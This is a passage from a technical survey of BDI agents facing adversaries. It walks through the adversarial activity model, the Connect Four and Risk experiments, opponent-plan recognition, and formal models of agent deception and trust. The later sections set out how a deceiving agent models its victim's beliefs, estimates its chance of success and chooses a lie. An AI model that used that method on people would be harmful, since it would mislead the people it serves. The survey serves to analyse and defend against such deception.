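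The third requirement is self-monitoring. Swarup argues that an agent that cannot detect attacks on its agency "effectively doesn't have agency", because it might keep replanning while an adversary defeats every plan. This is too strong if it means that the agent must detect every attack. The brain-in-a-vat result shows that no agent can do that, so nobody would have agency. His example also does not fit the default behaviour of PRS, which stops after trying each plan once. But an agent can stop without detecting an attack. A courier that gives up after an opponent blocks both roads has done what the opponent wanted and still does not know why it failed. A more defensible requirement is that the agent detect the attacks its evidence allows it to detect.

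Finally, Swarup wants to measure how much agency an attack removes by comparing an agent's position before and after it. He does not ask for one number that would rank all agents, since whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal. The payoffs in a BDI model alone cannot measure the agency lost in an attack. If an opponent persuades the courier to want a long break more than the delivery, the courier gets what it now wants, and its new payoffs show no loss.

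### What BDI users thought was missing in 1998

Researchers discussed the model's limits long before Swarup. In the questions for their panel, held at a 1998 workshop and published in 1999, Georgeff and colleagues noted that the basic BDI model seemed unsuited to systems that must learn. They added that its architecture made no provision for "explicitly multi-agent aspects of behaviour", whereas two newer architectures, InteRRaP and TouringMachines, did. The published text contains answers from Georgeff, Pollack and Tambe.

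Georgeff defended the model as a way to cope with uncertainty and change. He wrote that people can recover from a missed train because they remember where they wanted to go. He also thought that dividing a system into several agents would contain the spread of uncertainty, since each agent would deal with its local problems. This division offers less protection if an opponent can deceive one agent and let it pass the false belief to the others.

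Pollack answered that a theory of how intentions focus reasoning only has to be compatible with learning and social life, not explain them, and she saw no evidence that it was incompatible. She was concerned with practical gaps. Designers needed good algorithms for weighing an option against existing plans, combining new plans with old ones, and deciding when to fill in the details of a partial plan.

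Tambe compared BDI systems with Soar, an architecture based on cognitive psychology. He thought BDI systems lacked Soar's method of learning from experience and its truth maintenance system, which keeps the agent's state consistent. Truth maintenance systems commonly record which beliefs depend on which others. After discovering a lie, the courier could use such a record to find and withdraw the conclusions it had drawn from the lie.

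None of the three answers mentions deception or attacks on an agent's reasoning. The panellists knew of adversarial applications, since Tambe points out that both PRS and Soar had been used to simulate air combat, but their examples of social behaviour are cooperative. Tambe describes his teamwork system, and Pollack cites a study of how commitment can increase cooperation. A short panel discussion cannot show what the whole field thought, but it suggests that "multi-agent" mainly meant cooperative agents.

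### What a designer can add

The best defence of the BDI model is that it is a general schema that designers can fill in as they need. Pollack's broad definition covers any model that explains action through beliefs, desires and intentions. It does not limit what the beliefs are about, so an agent can have beliefs about liars.

Jason already supports this. As the Jason documentation explains, each belief can carry a label that shows whether it came from another agent, from perception or from the agent itself. In one of Boissier's examples, an agent called Tom believes that Alice is a liar, and the label names both Tom and another agent, Bob, as sources. Another example contains a plan that applies only if the agent considers the sender sincere. The same idea gives the courier a rule for reports that the clinic is closed:

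```
+closed(clinic)[source(S)] : sincere(S)
    <- .drop_intention(deliver).
```

If this is the courier's only rule for giving up the delivery, a report from a sender it does not consider sincere will not make the courier abandon it. The rule separates the report from the decision to act on it, which the basic 1995 loop does not do.

The defence depends on the courier having correct beliefs about who is sincere. Tom's belief about Alice came partly from Bob, so Bob could use the same mechanism to discredit an honest agent. A sincere message can also be false, because its sender may have been deceived. The label for perception does not protect against a false road sign, because the courier perceives it the same way as a genuine one.

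Designers also have to decide what a message means. Vieira and colleagues describe an influential 1994 definition of the `tell` message by Labrou and Finin. Its precondition is that the sender believes the content, and once the act is complete, the receiver knows that the sender believes it. A lie fails the precondition, so the definition doesn't cover what a lie does to the receiver. Vieira and colleagues avoid the problem by defining what a message changes in the receiving agent, whatever the sender believes. Kuznets instead takes a message to mean that the sender believes the content if the sender is working correctly. An agent can accept that statement without accepting the content.

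Designers can extend the treatment of other agents' intentions in the same way. *Intentions in Equilibrium* describes BDI agents that consider one another's intentions when choosing their own, even though they share no goal or plan.

Rao and Georgeff can also reply that they never claimed their model was complete. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needed all three of beliefs, desires and intentions, while sociologists and researchers in distributed AI doubted that these three were enough. Rao and Georgeff answered both groups by arguing for "the necessity (though not the adequacy)" of the three attitudes, and only in domains with the characteristics they listed. Swarup's demand for further components is consistent with that claim.

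### Which charge survives

These replies make it possible to separate what a BDI model cannot express from what the standard architecture merely does not supply.

| What is missing | Can a BDI model express it? | What the designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent with its own goals | Yes | Beliefs about the opponent's desires and plans |
| Distrust of a source | Yes | Source labels and rules that use them |
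| Checks on the agent's own reasoning | Yes | Metalevel plans |
| Doubt about a belief the agent now holds | Not under the KD45 axioms | Degrees of belief or different axioms |
| A way to tell apart reports that arrive exactly alike | No, and neither can any other model that uses only the agent's record | Further evidence or an assumption about who may be faulty |
| The difference between giving up a goal and losing it to an attack | Not with the three attitudes alone | A condition on how the attitudes came about |

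BDI models can therefore represent adversaries and liars, although the standard architecture does not include them. This is a mild criticism, since the design was never called adequate. A designer who knows about the problem can add what is missing, but an agent built to the 1995 specification without additions will treat an attack as bad luck or as new information.

The more serious objection, in the last row of the table, is that an agent can pass verification even after an opponent has manipulated its beliefs or goals. Rao and Georgeff want designers to be able to verify that an agent will show "all and only the desired behaviours" in a known environment. The courier that gives up the delivery after a forged report can pass such a test, because its beliefs are consistent and its commitment strategy allows it to drop a goal it believes is impossible. The courier that an opponent has talked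 into taking a long break can also pass, since its new goal and intention are consistent.

The axioms govern how beliefs, desires and intentions fit together and when the agent may drop an intention. They set no conditions on how the agent acquires its beliefs and desires, and an attack on deliberation changes that process. Source labels and metalevel plans can provide evidence of such a change, but the designer still has to specify which influences count as interference. A traffic office that truthfully reports a closed bridge also changes the courier's beliefs and makes it abandon a plan, and a specification for adversarial settings has to distinguish that report from the forged one.

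## How to add an opponent with its own goals

To add an opponent to a BDI model, a designer has to decide what the agent believes about the opponent and how it acts on those beliefs. *An Adversarial Environment Model for Bounded Rational Agents in Zero-Sum Interactions* (Zuckerman, Kraus and colleagues, 2007) proposes rules for both. Its model covers zero-sum settings, such as chess or an auction for a single object, in which whatever one side gains the others lose. The model describes one agent's mental state in the notation of SharedPlans, an earlier theory of collaboration by Grosz and Kraus. Later work, including *The adversarial activity model for bounded rational agents* (2012), calls the model the adversarial activity model.

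### The four conditions

According to Zuckerman and colleagues, an agent is in an adversarial environment if it meets four conditions:

1. It intends to achieve its own goal.
2. It believes that its goal is in full conflict with the goal of each opponent.
3. It believes that each opponent intends to achieve that conflicting goal.
4. It has beliefs about each opponent's profile, though these may be incomplete.

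Two goals are in full conflict if achieving one rules out achieving the other. The paper's formula is weaker because it only requires one side to have some action such that, if the action achieves that side's goal, nothing the other side does achieves the other goal. An action that never achieves its side's goal satisfies this trivially, so a designer should implement the verbal definition rather than the formula.

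The third condition is there because an opponent may have a conflicting goal but still be deciding whether to pursue it. The profile in the fourth condition contains everything the agent knows about an opponent, including its weaknesses, abilities, intentions and trustworthiness. The designer can supply the profile, or the agent can learn it from past encounters.

All four conditions concern the agent's own intentions and beliefs, so one player in a game can be in an adversarial environment while the other is not. Zuckerman and colleagues give the example of a child who plays to beat a parent, while the parent plays to teach the child. This also limits the model. An opponent who wants the medicine to arrive after noon is in full conflict with the courier, but if that opponent forges a message from the traffic office, the courier may not know that it has an opponent. In that case, the courier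 doesn't meet the second and third conditions, and the model's rules don't apply.

Many conflicts are also not zero-sum. Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, reject "opposite goals" as a definition because agents in an open system usually share some goals and may clash over one issue or for a short time. They call an action adversarial if the agent had an alternative that would have been much better for everyone's total welfare, with little or no loss to itself. No move in a zero-sum game is adversarial in this sense, because the total never changes. The definition covers someone who closes the bridge to all traffic just to delay one parcel, but not an opponent who is very well paid to stop the courier, because that opponent would lose a lot by holding back.

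### The six axioms

The agent rates its options with a function called Eval, which estimates an action's expected utility in a given situation. An action that scores above a threshold, TrH, counts as highly beneficial. Eval must give its highest value to an action that achieves the goal, and at least TrH to one that achieves an important subgoal.

| Axiom | When it applies | What the agent considers doing |
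|---|---|---|
| Goal achieving | One action would achieve its goal | That action |
| Preventive act | It believes an opponent is about to take a highly beneficial action | An action that stops the opponent, even if it brings the agent no closer to its own goal |
| Suboptimal tactical move | It foresees a chain of moves and replies that ends in a highly beneficial action for itself alone | The first move of the chain, even if another move scores higher now |
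| Profile detection | It has no highly beneficial action, but some move would draw a harmless and revealing reply | That move |
| Alliance formation | There are three or more agents, and several would each do better by accepting common limits on their actions | A temporary alliance |
| Evaluation maximisation | No other axiom applies | The action with the highest Eval |

Each axiom produces a potential intention, an option the agent has not yet checked against its other intentions. The axioms therefore do a similar job to the opportunity analyzer in the 1988 design, which also proposed responses to threats.

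The agent may foresee a chain of moves because the rules force the opponent's replies, as when a king is in check in chess, or because the agent knows the opponent's habits. Zuckerman and colleagues illustrate alliances with Risk, a board game of world conquest. Players might agree not to attack each other in certain territories until a stronger rival's army falls below a set size. Each still wants to win alone, so nobody makes sacrifices for a partner. An accurate profile of a partner helps a player predict when that partner will break the agreement.

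Without its references to time and situation, the preventive-act axiom is

BEL(Do(opponent, β) ∧ Eval(opponent, β) > TrH) ∧ BEL(Do(agent, α) → ¬Do(opponent, β)) → PotInt(agent, α).

In words, the agent considers doing α if it believes that the opponent will do β, that β is highly beneficial to the opponent, and that α would stop β. Suppose the courier learns that somebody is on the way to lower the barrier at the bridge. It could phone the bridge keeper and ask him to guard the barrier. Neither of the courier's two delivery plans includes this call, because the call doesn't move the medicine closer to the clinic.

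### A worked position in Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each six squares high. The first to get four in a line in any direction wins. In this invented position, White has made four moves and Black three, so it is Black's turn.

```
row 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   W  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   W  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3   W  .  .  .  .  .  .
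row 2   B  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1   W  .  .  B  B  .  .
column  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

White can win on its next move by dropping a disc into column 1. Zuckerman and colleagues score a position from every possible line of four squares. A line that contains only black discs and empty squares earns Black 1 point for one disc, 4 for two and 8 for three. White earns points the same way, and the position's score is the difference between the two totals.

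| Black's move | Black's lines | White's lines | Score | What White can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 4 | 33 | 13 | 20 | Win in column 1 |
| Column 1 | 20 | 6 | 14 | No immediate win |

No other move scores more than 16. An agent that looks only at the position after its own move therefore plays column 4, which builds several lines at once, and loses. An agent using the axioms first checks whether it can win immediately, and it can't. It then considers White's move in column 1, which would achieve White's goal and is therefore highly beneficial to White. Black can prevent this by taking the square, so the proposed move under the preventive-act axiom is column 1.

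An agent that searched one move further would find the same block without the axiom. The axiom is more useful when the danger is further ahead than the agent can search or when the agent's estimates are poor.

The axiom can also apply too late. Suppose White had three discs in the middle of the bottom row, with an empty square at each end. The axiom would prompt Black to block either end, and White would win at the other. Black should have acted when White had only two discs there. The axiom prompts this only if the designer has made a row of three a subgoal or set the threshold low enough.

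### When the axioms agree with minimax

Minimax, the classical search method for two-player games, picks the move with the best guaranteed result, assuming that the opponent always makes its best reply. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that if both players have unlimited computing power and Eval equals the true utility, an agent that follows the axioms makes the same move as minimax or one of equal utility.

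The proof takes the axioms in order. If the agent can win at once, the axioms and minimax both choose a winning move. If the opponent threatens a highly beneficial action, preventing it gives the agent the highest utility, so minimax prevents it too. The tactical axiom does not apply because the agent knows its opponent plays perfectly and can't expect it to fall into a trap. Profile detection does not apply because the agent has nothing left to learn, and alliances need a third player. In all other situations, the agent maximises Eval, which is now the true utility.

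The proof is only a sketch, and one step needs an extra assumption. Several moves may stop the same threat, and the preventive-act axiom does not rank them, so the agent matches minimax only if it chooses the move with the highest utility.

The theorem shows that the axioms do no harm when the agent has perfect information about utility and unlimited time. Real agents have neither, so the theorem cannot show that the axioms help them.

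### Evidence from 123 logged games

Zuckerman and colleagues first looked for such evidence in 123 games people played by email. White won 57 and Black 66. They studied only Black's moves, because White moves first and can force a win with perfect play. A program searched three moves deep and measured how far each of Black's moves fell short of the best available score. For each game, they averaged the three largest shortfalls. These averages had a mean of 13.20 points in the games Black lost and 8.70 in the games Black won.

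| Average of Black's three largest shortfalls | Share of Black's wins |
|---|---|
| More than 11.5 points | 12% |
| 4 to 11.5 points | 83% |
| Less than 4 points | 5% |

Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that Black gains from moderately suboptimal moves and rarely wins without them. The table doesn't support this. Its three figures add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of Black's wins, not win rates for each style of play. If they cover all 66 wins, about three came from games with shortfalls under 4 points. Black may have played only three games that way and won them all. Comparing the styles also requires the number of losses in each range. The 11.5-point limit came from the same games, so they cannot test it independently.

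"Suboptimal" here means only that a move scored badly by a simple formula. In many of its wins, Black dropped a disc into an isolated column, apparently wasting a turn, and later built a winning threat on that disc. This may have been a good move that the formula scored too low. The games are therefore evidence that strong players see things the formula misses, but not that an agent should choose moves it considers inferior.

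Black made an average of 2.8 preventive moves in the games it lost and 1.5 in those it won. Losing players usually face more threats, so this difference does not show that blocking is a mistake. A few players failed to block an obvious threat or to complete their own line of four. Zuckerman and colleagues removed these games from the analysis but took them as a sign that even the two simplest axioms are worth stating explicitly.

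The logs contained no repeated encounters between players, so Zuckerman and colleagues could not use them to test the value of a profile. They instead cite an experiment by Markovitch and Reger in which a Connect Four program raised its winning rate from 0.556 to 0.69 by learning its opponent's weaknesses.

### Experiments with and without the axioms

A better test is whether the same agent wins more when given the axioms. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Adversarial Activity Model* (2008), Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein wrote a function for each axiom they used. Each function proposes an action if the agent has the beliefs the axiom requires, and another function chooses among the proposals.

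The Connect Four experiment used six agents with evaluation functions of different quality, and a second version of each with the axioms. Each of the 12 agents played 198 games against the others at search depths of 3, 5 and 7. All six agents won more games with the axioms. The gain was small for the agents with the crudest evaluation functions and largest for two with functions of medium quality.

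They then turned to Risk, which is too complicated for classical search. They added the axioms to an existing agent that relied on an evaluation function, and made owning a continent a subgoal.

| Risk experiment | Wins without axioms | Wins with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Classic map, 1,741 six-player games, opponents drawn at random | 11.79% | 26.84% |
| Randomly generated maps | 9.16% | 21.36% |
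| Classic map, five fixed weak opponents, 1,000 games for each version | 31.8% | 57.1% |

Chance could account for only a few points of the 25-point difference in the last experiment, so the axioms clearly improved this agent. It was still not the best player, since a program called KillBot won 32.54 per cent on the classic map.

Zuckerman and colleagues added the axioms together, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped. The gain in Risk, for example, might come mostly from blocking rivals who are about to complete a continent. The opponents were also existing programs written without this agent in mind. A person who had studied the axioms might provoke preventive moves to waste the agent's turns.

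The games also leave out most of what an adversary could do to the courier. A Connect Four player cannot hide a disc, send the opponent a false report about the board or delete one of the opponent's plans. A higher winning rate in such games therefore does not show how well an agent would resist those attacks.

### Predicting an opponent from its plans

The adversarial activity model lets the agent hold any belief about an opponent, but has no method for predicting the opponent's next action. Rao and Murray's simulated pilots make this prediction by watching for the steps of plans they know the enemy has. A pilot carrying out a plan can try its options one at a time, but an observer has to follow them all at once because it doesn't know which one the enemy has chosen.

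To keep this manageable, the observer watches only for desires it has decided to recognise, such as the desire to intercept during the intercept phase. If it sees a pincer attack, it responds with a cut-off intercept, and vice versa. But it will miss a manoeuvre it was not looking for, even if it knows the manoeuvre and has a clear view of it. The system also assumes that changes in belief are consistent with each other, so it does not handle conflicting reports. Rao and Murray illustrate the method with one engagement and do not measure how much it helps.

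In *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling*, Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues (2020) measured the value of knowing an opponent's plans. Their agent has several intentions and must decide which to advance next. The modeller gives it a goal-plan tree for each of its own goals and each of the opponent's. The tree shows which plans can achieve the goal and which actions and subgoals each plan contains. The modeller also supplies a payoff for every goal either agent completes. In the adversarial tests, the agent gained 1 for each goal it completed and lost 1 for each goal the opponent completed.

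Before each step, the agent simulates many ways both sides could continue, assuming the opponent pursues its own payoff. It then takes the step that did best in the simulations. It can also pass, since advancing its own plan may help the opponent.

Each side had six goals, and the results are averages over 100 randomly generated sets of trees. Against a similar scheduler that ignored other agents' plans, the agent completed 0.706 more goals than its opponent. The opponent completed 4.71 goals, compared with 5.36 when it played a copy of itself. An agent that saw only half of the opponent's trees still completed 0.465 more goals than the opponent.

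Some opponents were harder to obstruct than others. One that chose its next step at random achieved 3.85 goals against a copy of itself but only 3.00 against the agent that saw all the trees. One that finished each intention before starting the next, whenever it could, fell only from 4.70 to 4.45. Dann and colleagues suggest that working this way protects a plan from interruption. If they are right, firm commitment, besides saving deliberation time, leaves fewer half-finished plans for an opponent to disrupt.

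These figures probably understate what a determined opponent could do, because the random trees contained no "wrecker plans", plans whose only purpose is to undo another agent's goal. Dann and colleagues compare their agent to a mole that obstructs others while seeming to follow its own plans.

The method also depends on information that an adversary has good reason to hide. *Multiagent Intention Progression with Blackbox Agents* points out that the 2020 scheduler assumes agents have access to each other's plans. *Multi Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* relaxes a related assumption by letting the agent recognise the others' current goals while it acts. Dann, Yao and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Reward Machines* that existing approaches assume other agents' programs are known or similar to the predicting agent's own. An opponent who knew this could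 act in ways the agent would never choose for itself.

### Opponents that respond to the agent

An opponent may also make predictions. *Intentions in Equilibrium* therefore defines when a combination of intentions is stable. It gives each agent a value for every set of desires and a cost for every set of actions. An agent's benefit is the value of the desires satisfied by all agents' workable intentions, minus the cost of its own actions. A combination is Nash stable, a term based on Nash equilibrium in game theory, if no agent expects to gain by changing only its own intentions.

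The result depends on whose beliefs one uses to calculate the benefits. In the paper's example, Alice owns an office and wants a holiday, but the office stays open without her only if Bob is well. Bob is ill, and being well is worth 100 to him. Antibiotics cost 20 and would cure him. A homeopathic remedy costs 10 and would not, although Bob believes it would. For Alice, an open office is worth 150, an open office and a holiday together are worth 210, and going on holiday costs 30.

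| | Stable by each agent's own beliefs | Stable by the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Takes the remedy | Takes antibiotics |
| Alice | Stays at work | Goes on holiday |
| Bob's actual benefit | −10 | 80 |
| Alice's actual benefit | 150 | 180 |

If the seller of the remedy had planted Bob's false belief, the comparison would put the damage at 90 for Bob and 30 for Alice, whom the seller never contacted. The adversarial activity model can't express these amounts. But actions in the model used here change the world, not other agents' beliefs, so it can represent Bob's belief and the damage to him but not the seller's act of deceiving him.

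A stable combination of intentions may not exist. In another of the paper's examples, Alice wants to go to the pub only if Bob stays away, and Bob wants to go only if Alice is there. The courier is in the same position if its opponent can block one road and a blocked road makes it late. Whatever the courier and its opponent intend, one of them would rather switch. The courier can still toss a coin to choose its road just before it leaves. If the opponent has to choose which road to block without seeing the result, the courier has a 50% chance of arriving on time, whichever road the opponent blocks.

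To check whether a combination is stable, an agent needs to know every other agent's beliefs, desires, recipes, values and costs. The check can take very long, but it is fast if each agent has at most one intention or only a few recipes.

A more cautious designer can look for a plan that works whatever the opponent does. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* presents a tool, ATLantis, that derives AgentSpeak plans from a logic of strategic ability. In this logic,

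⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ F delivered

means that the courier has a strategy that eventually leads to delivery, whatever all the other agents do. The formula is true if the opponent can close only the bridge, because the courier can take the ring road. It is false if the opponent can keep both roads closed.

This guarantees less when the agent is uncertain. The tool accepts a formula if the agent has a winning strategy in each situation it considers possible, even if different situations call for different actions. Suppose the opponent has closed one of two roads and the courier doesn't know which. The open road would work in either case, so the tool accepts the formula, even though the courier doesn't know which way to drive.

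The modeller must supply a complete and deterministic model of the setting, and only one agent in it can be uncertain. Even for a small game with two agents on a grid of 12 squares, ATLantis generated 11,025 plans for one agent in just under five minutes. Each plan begins by dropping all the agent's earlier intentions, so an opponent who can change the agent's beliefs can repeatedly make it start again. The plans have been tested only in a game where the two agents cooperate to mine a treasure, and not yet against an opponent.

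*BDI-Dojo* (2021) uses training to deal with responsive opponents. Developers still write the agent's plan recipes, but the agent learns by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) against adversaries that learn the same way. This could prepare it for tactics its developers did not foresee, though it will not prepare it for kinds of attack that the training adversary cannot carry out.

### Which attacks the methods cover

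These methods probably deal mainly with attacks 1 and 6 of the six that Swarup lists. Attack 1 makes an agent's actions fail, and attack 6 leaves it only bad options. Both occur in Connect Four, where a player can defeat the other player's plan with a block, or leave the other player only losing moves by making a row of three with two open ends.

| Method | What the modeller must supply | Attacks it covers |
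|---|---|---|
| Adversarial activity model | An evaluation function, a threshold, subgoals and a profile of each opponent | 1 and 6 |
| Recognition in air combat | The opponent's plans and the desires to watch for | 1, and 6 if the plan is a trap |
| Intentions in equilibrium | Every agent's beliefs, desires, recipes, values and costs | 1 and 6, and the false beliefs that 4 and 5 leave behind |
| Intention-aware scheduling | The opponent's goal-plan trees and everyone's payoffs | 1 and 6 |
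| BDI-Dojo | Plan recipes, a training environment and a learning adversary | Whichever attacks the training adversary can carry out |
| Plans from strategic logic | A complete model of states, actions and their effects | 1 and 6 |

The expectation is largely correct, because in most of these methods the opponent acts only on the world, not on the agent's reasoning.

A designer could extend two of the methods to handle deception. A training adversary that can send false messages might teach a BDI-Dojo agent to distrust them. Recognition plans could also describe a deception. Each of the three messages that stopped the courier reported a closure on the road it had just taken, and a courier watching for this pattern could have recognised it by the third message. It would have needed a record of who sent each message and when, and the designer would have had to anticipate the trick.

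Attack 3 is harder to fit into any of these methods because it can remove the conflict they start from. If an opponent persuades the courier to take a long break instead of delivering the medicine, the courier's new goal and the opponent's goal can both be achieved. The adversarial activity model's second condition then no longer holds, so under that model the courier's environment stops being adversarial once the attack has worked.

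## How to model deception and let the agent detect it

An opponent can stop the courier by lowering a barrier, without knowing what the courier believes. To make the courier turn back on an open road, the opponent has to tell a lie that the courier will accept and act on. Planning that lie requires nested beliefs, which are beliefs about another agent's beliefs, and some idea of how a message will change what the courier believes.

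### What a deceiver needs

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver thinks is false, for the sake of a further goal. They set three preconditions:

- The victim lacks some information and knows it, so it asks.
- The victim does not yet have the belief that the deceiver wants it to reach.
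- The deceiver has a model of the victim's mind.

A deceiver can volunteer information without being asked, as the courier's opponent did, but it needs a model of its victim. An agent that knows nothing about its victim can cause a false belief only by accident.

In their example, Ivan will buy a car if he believes it is safe. Donald, the dealer, believes that the BMW is unsafe and wants Ivan to buy it. Donald adds each answer he could give, in turn, to his list of Ivan's beliefs and works out what Ivan would conclude. He finds that "safe" leads to a sale and "unsafe" does not.

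Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how far Ivan trusts him, how well he can read that trust, and how confident he is in his model of Ivan. If each is 0.8, the estimate is 0.51. A reckless deceiver lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one if it is at least 0.75. If the estimate is below his threshold, Donald tells the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues do not explain how to obtain the three numbers. Multiplying them also treats them as independent, although a dealer who reads Ivan's trust well probably has a better model of him too.

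Donald's search looks for an answer with the right effect, and that answer may be true. Other work distinguishes between kinds of dishonesty. In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) had already programmed an agent that could do all three, though it was certain of its victim's beliefs and did not simulate the victim's reaction. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) also define withheld information and half-truths, using a logic of belief, intention and communication. In ordinary terms, these kinds of dishonesty differ as follows.

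| Kind of dishonesty | What somebody does to the courier |
|---|---|
| Lie | Says that the bridge is closed, knowing that it is open |
| Bullshit | Says that the bridge is closed without having checked or caring |
| Withheld information | Knows that the bridge is closed and keeps quiet |
| Half-truth | Says truthfully that there are roadworks at the bridge, but not that they affect only the footpath |

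### Nested beliefs in Jason

Sarkadi and colleagues implemented their model in Jason, because it already labels each belief with its source. Two of their rules, slightly simplified, are:

```
believes(Ag, P) :- P[source(Ag)].
believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P).
```

The first rule is that if agent Ag has told me P, I conclude that Ag believes P. The second is that if Ag believes P and would infer C from it, I conclude that Ag believes C. Donald uses the same kind of reasoning to work out what Ivan would conclude from a new answer. The first rule works only if the speaker is sincere, so an agent that applies it to a liar will be wrong about the liar's beliefs as well as about the world.

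They also extend the message rules of Vieira and colleagues to cover a deceptive exchange. When Donald receives a question, he checks that Ivan does not know the answer, that a certain answer would lead Ivan to the conclusion Donald wants, and that the estimate of success is high enough. When Ivan receives the reply, he adds the answer to his beliefs if a trust function returns true, and adds the opposite if it returns false.

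### When distrust helps the deceiver

That last rule has an unwelcome effect. A sceptical Ivan believes an answer only if his trust in Donald is at least 0.75. The table shows the model applied to the car sale, with Donald's skill and confidence both set to 0.8.

| Ivan's trust | Donald's estimate | Donald | Donald's answer | What Ivan believes | Does Ivan buy the unsafe car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
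| 0.4 | 0.26 | Cautious | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | Reckless | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | Cautious | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | Reckless | Safe | Safe | Yes |

In the top row, Donald doesn't dare to lie, but Ivan mistakes his honest answer for a lie, and Donald gets the sale anyway. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and consider it their most important result.

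Scepticism never protects Ivan from a cautious Donald. The estimate cannot exceed Ivan's trust, so a cautious Donald lies only when that trust is at least 0.75, and at that level a sceptical Ivan believes him. Below 0.75, Donald is honest, but Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald says.

This happens because Ivan has only two responses. A designer can let him ignore the answer and stay ignorant as a third. A courier that distrusts the message "the bridge is closed" has no reason to conclude that the bridge is open. The rule also makes the record inaccurate, since it stores the opposite of what Donald said and lists Donald as the source.

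### What a trust score misses

A more careful agent adjusts its trust based on experience. *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion* proposes that trust should guide an agent when its beliefs contradict each other, and that this trust should erode each time the agent is misled. The paper counts the agent's own perception among the sources that can lose trust. This would help a courier that has met several false road signs, since Jason gives everything the courier sees the same source label.

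A score based on truthfulness doesn't catch half-truths or withheld information, so the informant who mentioned the roadworks has a perfect record. A liar can also earn a good record before lying, and an agent that updates its beliefs correctly will come to trust the liar.

Suppose the courier is at the depot and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bridge is open. An informant reports that it is open. The courier considers two types of informant equally likely: a careful one, whose reports are right 95 per cent of the time, and a careless one, whose reports are right half the time. On average, then, it expects a report to be right 72.5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is open rises to

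0.3 × 0.725 / (0.3 × 0.725 + 0.7 × 0.275) ≈ 0.53.

With the payoffs used before, the courier takes the bridge only above 0.6, so it chooses the ring road and arrives at 11:50.

Now suppose the informant has first sent five reports about minor roads, all of them correct. A careful informant would get all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a careless one with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The courier is now 96 per cent sure that the informant is careful. It gives the next report a 93 per cent chance of being right, so the same message raises the probability of an open bridge to 0.86. It drives to the bridge, finds it closed and arrives at 12:20.

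The courier's arithmetic was correct, but its list of types left out a patient liar, who tells the truth five times and then lies about the bridge. If the courier had given that type a prior probability of 10 per cent and split the rest equally between the other two, the five correct reports would have raised the patient liar's probability to 22 per cent, because a patient liar is even more likely than a careful informant to get all five right. The message would then have raised the probability of an open bridge to only 54 per cent, and the courier would have taken the ring road.

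### Sharing suspicions: Alert-BDI

Agents can also pool their experience. In *Alert-BDI*, Hegde and Singh (2013) propose "adaptive alertness": because security checks use resources, an agent should check more only when it faces more risk. Each agent collects its peers' reports on how truthful and responsive every neighbour has been, weights each report by the sender's reputation, and compares the totals with two thresholds.

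| | Truthful | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Cooperative | Noxious |
| Unresponsive | Suspicious | Malicious |

Responsiveness matters because an agent that rarely answers gives its peers little chance to notice when it starts lying. An agent that answers readily and spreads false information gets the worst label, noxious.

To limit communication, each agent consults only some of its neighbours, using a method modelled on glowworms. Every agent has a score G, which it updates by

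G(t) = (1 − ρ) G(t − 1) + γ J(t),

where J is how truthful it has just been and ρ and γ are constants. Others prefer to consult agents with high scores. Suppose ρ and γ are both 0.1 and J is 1 for the truth and 0 for a lie. An agent with a long honest record has a score of 1, and a lie lowers it only to 0.9. The patient liar could deceive the courier about the bridge and remain one of the agents that others consult.

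Hegde and Singh judge truthfulness with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that measures how far several raters agree, so a group of colluding liars can look truthful. Their algorithm also adds up the weighted reports without dividing by the total weight, so an agent's truthfulness total rises when more peers report on it, even if its behaviour stays the same. A designer should use an average instead. Hegde and Singh do not specify what an agent should do differently at each level of alertness, and they report no experiments.

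### Planning with beliefs about other agents' beliefs

The courier needs a richer list of types to represent an opponent who plans around the courier's beliefs. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) provides such a list by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and picks the action with the best expected total reward.

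The standard example is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Finding the prize scores 10, meeting the tiger scores −100, and listening scores −1. When the agent listens, the growl it hears comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. With one turn left, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure that the door is safe, because at 90 per cent the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. One growl makes the agent 85 per cent sure, and two from the same side make it 97 per cent sure.

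In the two-agent version of the tiger problem, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other agent as noise. If the agent assumes that the other opens a door in 20 per cent of turns, two growls from the same side make it 95 per cent sure that the tiger is there, instead of 97, and it never revises that assumption, however long they play.

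An interactive POMDP instead assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a state of the world and a model of the other agent. A model can be simple, such as "chooses at random". It can also be a type, which contains the other agent's beliefs, rewards, senses and available actions. After each turn, the agent updates its beliefs as follows:

1. For each model, it works out what the other agent probably did.
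2. It works out how both agents' actions changed the world.
3. It works out what the other agent then observed and how this changed the other agent's beliefs.
4. It raises the probability of the pairs that best predicted what it observed itself.

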